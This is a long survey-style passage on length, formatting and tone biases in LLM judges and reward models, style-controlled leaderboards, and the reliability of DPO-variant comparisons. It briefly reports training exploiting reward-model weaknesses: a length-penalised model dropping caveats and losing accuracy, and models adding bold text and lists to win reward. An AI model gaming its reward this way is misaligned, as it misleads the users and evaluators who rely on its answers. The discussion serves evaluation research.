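Hu and colleagues argue that judges respond to what longer answers contain rather than to length itself. They divide an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability is how acceptable the answer is regardless of length, and depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of abuse. Information mass is how much information the answer contains. They estimate it with conditional entropy, which measures how much new information a text adds given the prompt.

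Hu and colleagues tested this by changing one part at a time. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But when GPT-4 wrote more detailed answers without these defects, the win rate rose, and when it wrote concise ones, the win rate fell. So padding alone doesn't raise the win rate with this judge, but relevant detail does, even when it isn't needed. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. The judge chose an answer of nearly 600 words, while people preferred a much shorter one.

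Their alternative to the regression is AdapAlpaca, which compares answers of similar length from the start. GPT-4 writes five baseline answers to each prompt, one in each 200-word range from 0 to 1,000 words. The benchmark compares the tested model's answer with the baseline answer in the same range.

Hu and colleagues used AdapAlpaca to measure how much of DPO's gain comes from length. They compared TÜLU 2 models, a family of open models trained with SFT, before and after DPO.

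| Model size | Words per answer | AlpacaEval win rate | Length-matched win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 204 → 283 | 3.6% → 8.3% | 5.8% → 9.0% |
| 13B | 193 → 277 | 4.4% → 10.8% | 8.1% → 13.2% |
| 70B | 184 → 267 | 7.3% → 15.7% | 10.9% → 17.9% |

DPO still helps when response lengths match, but by less. In percentage points, the gain shrinks by about a third for the smallest model and a sixth for the largest. These figures probably understate the role of length, because the length-matched scores start higher, where the same improvement in strength adds more points. Odds allow a fairer comparison. DPO multiplied the odds of winning by 2.3 to 2.7 on AlpacaEval and by 1.6 to 1.8 on the length-matched AdapAlpaca. On the logarithmic scale that Bradley–Terry strengths use, matching lengths removes between a third and nearly half of the gain.

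This estimate is for DPO compared with no preference training. Two rival methods may produce answers of similar length, which would leave a smaller length difference to correct for.

### What length do people want?

Correcting for length makes sense if people don't value the extra text. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 different instructions, including one they wrote that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. They then asked 25 researchers and professionals in the tech industry to compare GPT-4's answers with the baseline's.

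| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's choices | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People's choices, matched lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

People clearly preferred the detailed answers, and the raw win rate was much closer to their choices than the controlled one. The controlled win rate estimates how the model would do if it wrote as much as the baseline, so Hu and colleagues go too far in taking this mismatch as evidence that the regression is unreliable. But the concise answers and the baseline answers both came from GPT-4, so a perfect correction should give a figure near 50%, and 35.2% is too low.

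But anyone using the concise model would get its short answers, not hypothetical longer ones, so 10.8% is the more relevant number for them. Length control is much more useful for testing whether a training method improved anything besides length than for predicting which answers people will choose.

When Hu and colleagues matched the answers' lengths, the judge's win rates were within about one point of people's, which suggests that much of the remaining disagreement between this judge and these people was about length. But the participants were reading answers to other people's questions, so they may have been more patient with a long answer than someone who needed a quick one.

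The preferred length also varies. In *PRIMEAPE*, people chose the longer answer most often in Hindi, in 85.6% of comparisons for relevance. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) criticise reward models for treating longer answers as better everywhere, and propose an adaptive correction. Zhao, Cai and colleagues develop another correction in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), but acknowledge that people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it. They question whether rewards should be uncorrelated with length.

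The regression's estimate of the length effect may also be biased, because it comes from ordinary answers rather than an experiment that changes length and holds content fixed. Suppose a model knows a lot about cooking and little about tax, so it writes long, good answers about cooking and short, poor ones about tax. It will win more often when its answers are longer, and the regression may count the effect of its knowledge as an effect of length. If that happens and the model's answers are longer than the baseline's on average, its controlled score will be too low. The prompt term helps only if the same prompts are hard for other models too.

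In a rough test using Hu and colleagues' length ranges, length control worked fairly well for answers of ordinary length but poorly for very long ones. The same GPT-4 model wrote all five sets of answers, so each should score about 50% after length control. The first four sets had raw scores from 21% to 71% and controlled scores of 44%, 47%, 51% and 54%. The longest answers, which averaged 913 words, scored 67% raw and 36% controlled.

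### Training without the length bias

Instead of correcting the score afterwards, developers can change the training. Park and colleagues subtracted a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective and followed the same steps that lead to DPO. The result is the DPO loss with one extra term:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,] + \alpha\,\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

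where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. If the preferred answer is longer, the extra term lowers the loss before the model has learned anything, so the pair has less influence on training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38, and a pair whose preferred answer is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. Ordinary DPO gives both 0.5.

The models trained with this loss wrote much shorter answers, and their win rates with a GPT-4 judge didn't change significantly. Since GPT-4 is biased towards long answers, this is good evidence that DPO had been adding unnecessary text. Park and colleagues also used a larger $\beta$ to train ordinary DPO models that wrote answers of the same length. Compared with these models, the new loss improved win rates by close to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries. Another variant of DPO, from *Length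 Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), cut length by 10 to 40% and still scored better than ordinary DPO.

Huang and colleagues correct the reward model's scores instead of changing the loss. They treat each score as true quality plus a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus by fitting a smooth curve through the scores of many answers, giving most weight to answers of similar length, and then subtract that bonus from each score. Correcting the scores of 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. The correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of about three points on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The method assumes that true quality is unrelated to length, which is doubtful given what people chose in Hu and colleagues' study.

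They then used the corrected scores to choose pairs for DPO.

| | Length-controlled win rate | Characters per answer | Average on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B before DPO | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| DPO, original scores | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| DPO, corrected scores | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B before DPO | 47.0% | 1,521 | 63.7 |
| DPO, original scores | 63.2% | 2,106 | 55.3 |
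| DPO, corrected scores | 70.5% | 1,780 | 58.3 |

The comparison of training methods is fair because each model had the same starting checkpoint, prompts and candidate answers. Correcting the scores added seven to ten points to the controlled win rate and produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO. A simple penalty per character did nearly as well for Llama, at 50.0%. But performance on other benchmarks, including maths and general knowledge, still fell below its pre-DPO level. Gemma gained more than 23 points with the judge but lost more than five points on these tests, so a model's controlled win rate can rise substantially while it gets worse at other things.

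Other researchers have tried to keep the reward model from learning a length bias. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that the preferred answer was shorter as often as it was longer. This worked very well on Stack Exchange, where the resulting answers were shorter than the SFT model's and beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, though, the reward model's correlation with length hardly changed. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) adds a second model to capture the length bias during training. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, adds pairs of answers designed to separate content from wordiness.

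Such corrections can do too little or too much. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), a length penalty and the loss from Park and colleagues shortened answers only modestly over repeated rounds of DPO. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports overcorrection in reward models that their developers had trained to have no length bias.

### What replaces length

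Penalizing length can lead training to exploit a reward model's other weaknesses instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3B Llama model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty. With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average rating of its own certainty rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%.

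Training with the same reward model but no length penalty did not change accuracy, so the penalty caused the fall. The model probably learned to cut caveats, because this shortens an answer and reward models tend to score confident answers highly. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the fall.

Lamparth and colleagues also retested Huang and colleagues' correction, with five reward models. This time a language model wrote several answers to each prompt and the reward model picked the best. The correction cut the average correlation between reward and length across all AlpacaEval answers from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones a reward model chooses between, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was larger than the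 original one. The controlled win rate got worse in two cases and better in two others.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has removed a bias or shifted it elsewhere, even if the true quality of every answer is known, because the trained model will write different answers. AlpacaEval avoids part of the problem by scoring the trained model's own answers, but it doesn't report whether they have become more confident or more flattering. Of 30 published papers on correcting such biases, Lamparth and colleagues found none that measured how confident the trained model's answers were. They recommend reporting this alongside length, flattery and correctness, for models trained from at least two starting points.

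## How much is formatting and tone?

A judge may also favour an answer because it looks tidy or sounds enthusiastic. This effect is harder to measure than that of length, because well-formatted answers often come from better models and tend to be longer. The cleanest test is to remove a single feature from an answer and ask the judge which version is better.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) ran this test on GPT-4 Turbo and six open models that score or compare answers. They collected seven chat models' answers to prompts from Chatbot Arena users. For each feature, they paired 200 answers that contained it with copies that had it removed. An unbiased judge would choose the original about half the time. The table shows how often each judge chose it, counting a tie as half a win.

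| Judge | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90% | 76% | 87% | 81% | 87% | 89% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99% | 89% | 97% | 78% | 75% | 85% |
| Pairwise-model | 97% | 94% | 71% | 64% | 85% | 48% |
| FsfairX | 96% | 69% | 15% | 29% | 65% | 60% |
| OffsetBias | 78% | 84% | 28% | 38% | 62% | 31% |
| ArmoRM | 98% | 51% | 55% | 35% | 27% | 29% |
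| Zephyr | 38% | 50% | 27% | 72% | 58% | 21% |

GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard, favoured all six features. The open models were less consistent. Most of them favoured bold text, but FsfairX, a Bradley–Terry reward model, usually chose the version without emoji. So the format a model learns in training may depend on which reward model ranked the training pairs.

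These percentages measure how consistent a bias is, but not how large. The two versions have nearly the same content, so even a small bias can decide between them. A reward model that added a hundredth of a point for bold text would choose the bold version every time, but that bonus would rarely outweigh a real difference in content. The result for links is also ambiguous, because removing a link removes some information.

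Corrections for other biases don't necessarily help with formatting. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several hidden biases, but not formatting bias. Its preference for bold text fell from 96% to 78%, but its preference for lists rose from 69% to 84%. ArmoRM, which scores several qualities of an answer separately, was close to neutral on lists and emoji. Zhang and colleagues think scoring specific qualities reduces the influence of format, but ArmoRM still chose bold text 98% of the time.

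### How training picks up a format

A very small amount of data can give a reward model a format bias. Zhang and colleagues removed every answer containing bold text or lists from a set of UltraFeedback pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It was nearly neutral on lists, choosing them 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these made up 0.14% of the data, about 100 pairs at most, the preference for lists rose to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. Adding the same share of bold pairs raised the preference for bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

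The next step was to train language models with these reward models. Llama 3 8B Instruct already used a lot of bold text and lists, and DPO made it use more, even with the reward model whose training data contained neither.

Zhang and colleagues also compared training methods from the same SFT checkpoint, allowing each the same number of reward model scores. Ordinary DPO trained on one batch of answers, iterative DPO used new answers in each round, and PPO used new answers throughout training. The models trained with iterative DPO and PPO used more bold text and lists than the one trained with ordinary DPO. After one round on 20,000 pairs, iterative DPO already produced about as much of this formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000.

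The deliberately planted bias wasn't unusually strong. The reward model with that bias chose bold text 83% of the time and lists 80%, while one trained on unaltered UltraFeedback pairs chose them 89% and 92.5% of the time. When a paper reports a higher win rate for an online method than for ordinary DPO, part of the difference may therefore come from the online method finding the format the judge prefers sooner.

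Deleting the affected pairs removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that has two outputs, one for quality and one for the effect of formatting. Training penalizes correlation between the quality score and the number of bold words or list items. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53%, with accuracy on the same questions at 72.8%.

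A corrected reward model changed the ranking of models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose two places to first. Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from sixth to eighth, and a copy with further preference training fell from fourth to sixth. The copy still ranked above the original, so bold text and lists probably don't account for all of its gain.

### Style control

People seem to share some of GPT-4's preferences. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, exclamation marks appeared in 18.5% of the answers people preferred and 15.8% of those they rejected. Zhang and colleagues conclude from such counts that people also favour bold text, lists and an affirmative tone, though usually less strongly than GPT-4. They find no similar preference among people for emoji and links. But the two answers in each vote came from different models. If stronger models use more formatting, preferred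 answers will contain more of it even if voters don't care.

Style control is an attempt to separate the two explanations. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced it in August 2024, when the research group LMSYS still ran Chatbot Arena. The method starts from the Bradley–Terry regression that already produced the ratings. For each vote, the regression uses the names of the two models and the winner. Style control adds four numbers, the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold elements and lists. The last three are features of Markdown, the simple code that chat models use to format text. The chance that model A's answer beats model B's becomes

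$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference in feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ measures how much that feature sways votes. A program finds the values of all the $\beta$s and $\gamma$s that best fit the votes. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\beta$ alone, which estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. AlpacaEval's length correction estimates a separate length effect for each model, but here every model shares the same four coefficients.

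The differences are relative to the two answers' total. If one answer has 600 tokens and the other 400, the length difference is

$$\frac{600 - 400}{600 + 400} = 0.2$$

With this formula, 20 extra tokens matter a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the result is 0.33, and hardly at all between answers of 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. A second normalization puts all four features on a common scale, so that one can compare their coefficients:

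| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. If one unit on the common scale is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models. An answer of the same length as its rival but one standard deviation ahead on lists, headers and bold text would win about 52%. By the earlier rough calculation, LSC-DPO's advantage over DPO corresponded to winning about 55% of votes, so an ordinary difference in length can affect votes as much as the choice between these two training methods.

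When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the formatting coefficients were about two to four times as large. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so these coefficients included some of the effect of length.

Before the correction, four well-known models shared sixth place on the leaderboard. Style control spread them out:

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both | Hard prompts, before and after both |
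|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 | 5 → 13 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 14 → 7 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but with both controls it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on hard prompts. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell much more clearly. These small, cheap models had ranked alongside much larger ones, and their style explains much of that high ranking.

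For Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini, controlling for formatting changed the rank more than controlling for length, although length has the larger coefficient. The size of a model's change also depends on how unusual its style is. When length is left out, the formatting coefficients absorb some of its effect, so the table doesn't show exactly how much of a model's change comes from each.

Users of a second platform had similar preferences. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard based on votes during ordinary chats. Users occasionally see an answer from the model they are talking to beside one from another model, with the models' names hidden, and choose between them. Answers 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%.

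When Scale AI controlled for length, formatting and loading time, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The version of o3 that Scale AI used often returned text without Markdown, and voters seem to have penalized it for that.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Arena extended style control to emoji and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, ignoring the user's messages. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative.

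Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena attributes this to some users asking chatbots to make fun of them and voting for the one that does it properly, which makes tone part of the task in those cases.

These win rates don't account for which model wrote each answer, so a model that is both cheerful and good would make cheerfulness look more persuasive than it is. The regression does adjust for the model. When Arena added emoji and tone to it, Grok 3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. These changes reflect emoji and tone together, so they don't show whether people like emoji. Zhang and colleagues had found no sign in older votes that people do.

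The Llama model was a special version that Meta had submitted to the leaderboard. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, arranged to test the public version as well, and changed its rules. The tone correction matters to users because a developer can tune one version of a model for votes and release a different one for download, as Meta did here.

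Arena said it would soon add the tone and emoji controls to every category. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the company has logged all changes to its ranking methods in a changelog since July 2025. Arena recorded no such addition there from August 2025 to late October 2026.

Arena still uses the older controls for length and formatting, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without them. The controlled version seems to be the default for text. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page on an independent tracking site, labels it the default for the rankings of 28 October 2026. The text ratings people usually quote are therefore probably corrected for length and formatting, but a cheerful tone may still raise them.

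In August 2025, Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It made an exception for search, using the uncorrected ranking as the default while it investigated. The effect of a list may also vary among text requests, in which case a single coefficient for all text prompts is a compromise between those that need lists and those that don't.

### Style control with an LLM judge

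Li and colleagues applied the same idea to Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 Turbo replaces human voters. They added answer length and the density of headers, bold text and lists to the benchmark's Bradley–Terry model. They then compared the resulting ranking with Arena's style-controlled ranking on hard English prompts.

The agreement measure gives a pair of models 1 if the benchmark and the voters both clearly separate them and put them in the same order, −1 if the orders differ, and 0 if either result is too close to call. Style-controlled Arena-Hard reached 98.6%, compared with 94.4% for ordinary Arena-Hard and 83.8% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The 98.6% must leave out the close pairs, because the benchmark clearly separated only 86.8% of all pairs. The two rankings therefore almost never contradict each other about clearly different models, but copies of one model trained with competing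 methods are seldom clearly different.

Li and colleagues also tried to raise scores by telling models to change their style. For Llama 3.1 70B, the results were:

| Instruction | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Use Markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Don't use Markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail added nine points to the ordinary score and nothing to the controlled one. Li and colleagues conclude that nobody can game the controlled score through length or Markdown. The table shows only that none of these four instructions raised it. Style still affects the controlled score, since the instruction to use Markdown lowered it by almost seven points. Perhaps the extra formatting came with worse content, but the correction may also be too strong for heavily formatted answers. If so, the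 controlled score would underrate a training method that produces them.

These were instructions to existing models, and a developer who trains a model directly on the controlled score would search much harder for ways to raise it. Features other than length and Markdown can also fool a judge. For example, automatic judges have given high scores to answers with no relevant content.

### Is style part of quality?

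Zhang and colleagues treat a preference for formatting as a bias to remove. LMSYS is less sure. In its post, LMSYS compares a model that gives correct but terse answers with one that is weaker on substance but writes long, attractive answers, and declines to call either better overall. It says the effect of style makes sense because people care about how an answer is written as well as what it contains.

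There are good reasons to count style as quality. A numbered list, for example, makes it easier to keep one's place in a recipe. Scale AI's chat interface displays Markdown as formatted text, so the people who voted against o3's plain answers saw something harder to read. Style control raises o3 from ninth to fifth by discounting a disadvantage that those users would have every day. It also applies the same coefficient to every list, whether the list sets out a recipe or breaks up a letter of condolence.

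Zhang and colleagues reply that, even if people genuinely like formatting, training raises the reward by whatever route is easiest, and adding bold text is easier than adding knowledge. A mild and reasonable preference in the data can therefore produce a model that formats everything. Users who want more lists can also ask for them, so a training method that mainly adds lists offers little beyond what an instruction could achieve. This seems a strong reason to report the style-controlled score beside the ordinary one when comparing methods.

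Like AlpacaEval's length correction, the regression behind the controlled score can count the effect of better content as an effect of style. LMSYS acknowledges this by calling its analysis observational.

Scale AI found, oddly, that its users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. It suggests that users may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also allows that a factor missing from the regression may explain the preference. Models that reason at length before answering are slower, and they did better on difficult prompts. Controlling for loading time moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from second place to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, the control lowered its rank partly because of that improvement.

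LMSYS named randomized trials as the next step. Such a trial would randomly show users a given answer with or without its formatting, so a difference in votes could come only from the formatting. Zhang and colleagues' pairs would suit such a trial because the two versions in each pair differ in just one feature, but the researchers showed the pairs only to models.

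## Do rankings of training methods survive a different judge and equal tuning?

Even a judge with no taste for length or bold text would give a noisy score, because it sees only a sample of prompts. In Qu and colleagues' comparison, four methods finished within half a point of each other on Llama3-8B. They include R-DPO, which is Park and colleagues' DPO loss with the charge for length, and ε-DPO, which adjusts β during training. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

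| Method | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 19.2% | 17.2% |
| R-DPO | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| ε-DPO | 19.6% | 19.4% |
| SimPO | 19.7% | 16.8% |
| LSC-DPO | 22.7% | 22.1% |

SimPO came first among the four on Llama and last on Qwen. If each prompt were simply a win or a loss, the 95% interval around DPO's 19.2% would extend

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.192 \times 0.808}{805}} \approx 0.027$$

or 2.7 points either way, so the order of the four on Llama means very little.

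The formula is only approximate, because AlpacaEval 2 averages probabilities, which vary less than wins and losses, and its length control adds a regression. Qu and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.2 points, which imply an interval of 2.0 to 2.4 points either way. More importantly, this is the uncertainty in one model's score, and comparing two methods requires the uncertainty in the difference between their scores.

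Both models answer the same prompts, so a paired test can compare them prompt by prompt. If a prompt is hard for one copy of Llama, it is probably hard for the other too, and subtracting their scores removes much of that shared variation. The standard error of the difference is

$$s_{A-B} = \sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\rho\, s_A s_B}$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two models' standard errors and $\rho$ is the correlation between their scores across prompts. With standard errors of 1.1 points and no correlation, the result is 1.6 points. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 1.1. LSC-DPO's lead of 3.5 points over DPO is then 3.2 standard errors instead of 2.2, which is much stronger evidence. SimPO's half-point lead over DPO is still less than half a standard error, and detecting a real gap of that size would take about 30,000 prompts.

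A paired test needs no new judging, because the prompt-level verdicts already exist. But readers can't compute it from a results table that gives only one standard error per model.

### Training the same method twice

A paired test can show that one checkpoint is better than another, but not that its training method is better. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the data, so a second run of the same method produces a different model. To measure this variation, researchers repeat the training with several random seeds, the numbers that determine those random choices.

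Li (2026, not the Li behind Arena-Hard), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 20 versions of DPO, including the original, using five seeds for each. The models were scored by accuracy on GSM8K, a school maths test, so no judge was involved. Ordinary DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. Two runs of the same method would therefore typically differ by two or three points, as much as many published gains.

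None of the other 19 variants beat DPO by a statistically significant margin, but some may still be better. With 19 comparisons, a false positive is likely at the usual significance threshold, so Li used a much stricter one. A variant whose scores varied as much as DPO's would have needed a lead of about six points to pass, and ORPO's lead of 4.1 points was not enough.

Li also found a bug that can hide seed variation altogether. The software that ordered the data ignored the seed, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs averaged 49.1%. Twelve of the 20 variants still ended with identical losses on all five seeds. The bug may therefore have affected that experiment too, so its standard deviations are uncertain.

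A difference can be larger than seed noise with one starting model and disappear with another. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) repeated the SimPO training recipe with five seeds per method and measured how often the model ranked a pair of answers correctly. On one 8B model, SimPO and two other methods without a reference model scored two to four points higher than the methods that use one, and SimPO's standard deviation was only 0.4. On a second 8B model, all methods were within 0.6 points of each other. Every score was close to the 50% that guessing would give, and Zhang and Ranganath showed that this ranking accuracy can diverge from win rate.

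### How much tuning matters

Changing one setting can matter far more than changing the method. Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with five starting values of β, the price of moving away from the reference model:

| Starting β | DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2% | 19.6% | 22.7% |
| 0.05 | 10.4% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| 0.10 | 8.7% | 12.9% | 19.1% |
| 0.30 | 8.3% | 8.8% | 15.3% |
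| 0.80 | 6.6% | 6.9% | 15.2% |

DPO's score differed by 12.6 points between its best and worst settings. With β at 0.80, a full round of preference training brought no improvement over the SFT model, which scored 6.8%.

This happens because a large β in the DPO loss makes the model mostly stop learning from a pair after a small change in the two answers' relative likelihood. A pair's weight in training starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.1 once β times the gap between the two answers' log-ratios reaches 2.2. With β at 0.80, the gap only has to reach 2.75, at which point the preferred answer has become about 16 times more likely relative to the rejected one. That is a small change for an answer hundreds of tokens long. With β at 0.01, the gap has to reach 220.

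In the same table, ε-DPO leads DPO by 0.4 points at β = 0.01 and by 5.2 points at β = 0.05. A paper that compared them only at β = 0.05 would use the same setting for both methods and still make ε-DPO look much better than it is.

DPO's best result came at the lowest β in the table, so an even lower value might do better. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested lower values on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B and found that a β of 0.003 worked best for DPO, with a higher learning rate than Qu and colleagues used. So LSC-DPO's lead over a fully tuned DPO may be smaller than 3.5 points.

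LSC-DPO adds a setting, a target for β times the gap. Qu and colleagues used a separate dataset to narrow it to between 0.35 and 0.45. Their main results use 0.40 for Llama and 0.35 for Qwen, the values that scored best on AlpacaEval 2. With 0.40 for both models, LSC-DPO would have scored 18.9% on Qwen, slightly behind R-DPO and ε-DPO. With 0.35 for both, its lead over DPO on Llama would have been 1.7 points. An extra setting gives a method more chances to score well on the test, and standard errors don't account for that.

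Meng and colleagues say that tuning is crucial for all methods of this kind, including DPO and their own SimPO. SimPO has two settings, β and the required margin γ, and they recommend a β of 2.0 to 2.5 and a γ of 0.5 to 1.5. SimPO needs a larger β than DPO because it averages over tokens, which makes its gaps much smaller. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's two settings are hard to tune and proposes a method with only one.

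Li set SimPO's β to 0.1 and its γ to 0.5. The target gap per token is γ divided by β, so it was 5, compared with 0.2 to 0.75 under the recommended settings. This may be why SimPO finished last among the 20 variants, 11.5 points behind DPO. But with the same settings, SimPO came first on a 7B model, at 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li attributes the change in ranking to model size, but it could also mean that poor settings hurt small models more.

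### A different judge

Qu and colleagues also tested whether SimPO's published results held up with a new judge. They took the Llama-3-8B checkpoints released by Meng and colleagues, all trained from the same SFT model, and used GPT-4.1 to judge them on the original Arena-Hard and on the hard prompts of version 2.0. Two of the training methods, CPO and SLiC-HF, use no reference model and keep an SFT term in the loss.

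| Checkpoint | Original Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as judge | Arena-Hard v2.0, GPT-4.1 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Every preference training method appears to have made the model worse. Meng and colleagues, using GPT-4 Turbo as judge, reported a score of only 3.3% for the same SFT model on the original version, and SimPO beat DPO by up to 7.5 points across their four setups. Their Mistral 7B results show the usual pattern, with SFT scoring 1.3%, DPO 10.4% and SimPO 16.6%. All nine methods they tried on Mistral 7B beat SFT.

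The SFT model's score therefore rose eightfold on the same prompts against the same baseline. GPT-4.1 may apply different criteria, such as favoring short answers over long, confident ones. The checkpoints may also have produced different answers because the sampling settings or prompt format changed. Qu and colleagues did not isolate the cause, which would require having GPT-4.1 score the original answers and several other judges score the new ones.

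Nobody can repeat the original test exactly, because OpenAI has retired its judge, the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Qu and colleagues left Arena-Hard out of their main results for this reason. But Meng and colleagues list the same model as the judge for AlpacaEval 2, and *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) still used it for both benchmarks. Qu and colleagues say they followed AlpacaEval 2's official settings, so it is unclear which model judged their results.

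SimPO still led DPO by 3.8 points on the original prompts, but on version 2.0 the two were too close to separate. A score of 1.8% on version 2.0 is about nine wins in 500, so the o3-mini baseline is too strong for the benchmark to measure 8B models well. The large gain from doing any preference training at all changed the most, although it had looked like the safest result.

Other recent results suggest that this reversal isn't general. Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, trained three models of three to four billion parameters with SFT, then with DPO or SimPO. They scored them on Arena-Hard against a weaker baseline, the instruction-tuned Gemma3-4B:

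| Starting model | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.5% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 7.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |

DPO beat SFT on all three models, while SimPO did no better than SFT on one and much worse on the other two. Afanasyev and Iov blame SimPO's loss, which can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, but DPO's loss has the same weakness. They also used one seed and the same settings for all three models, and they were introducing a competitor to DPO and SimPO. SimPO's collapse to 0.7% looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of the method.

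### Comparing methods after equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues made one of the most careful attempts at a fair comparison. They applied eight methods to the same SFT models, trying at least six values of β for each method and usually several learning rates. The experiments used about 651 GPU-days.

Giving every method the same β would have been unfair. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best values ranged from 0.0003 for two of the methods to 1.0 for SimPO. DPO's best value ranged from 0.003 to 0.1, depending on the model and the task.

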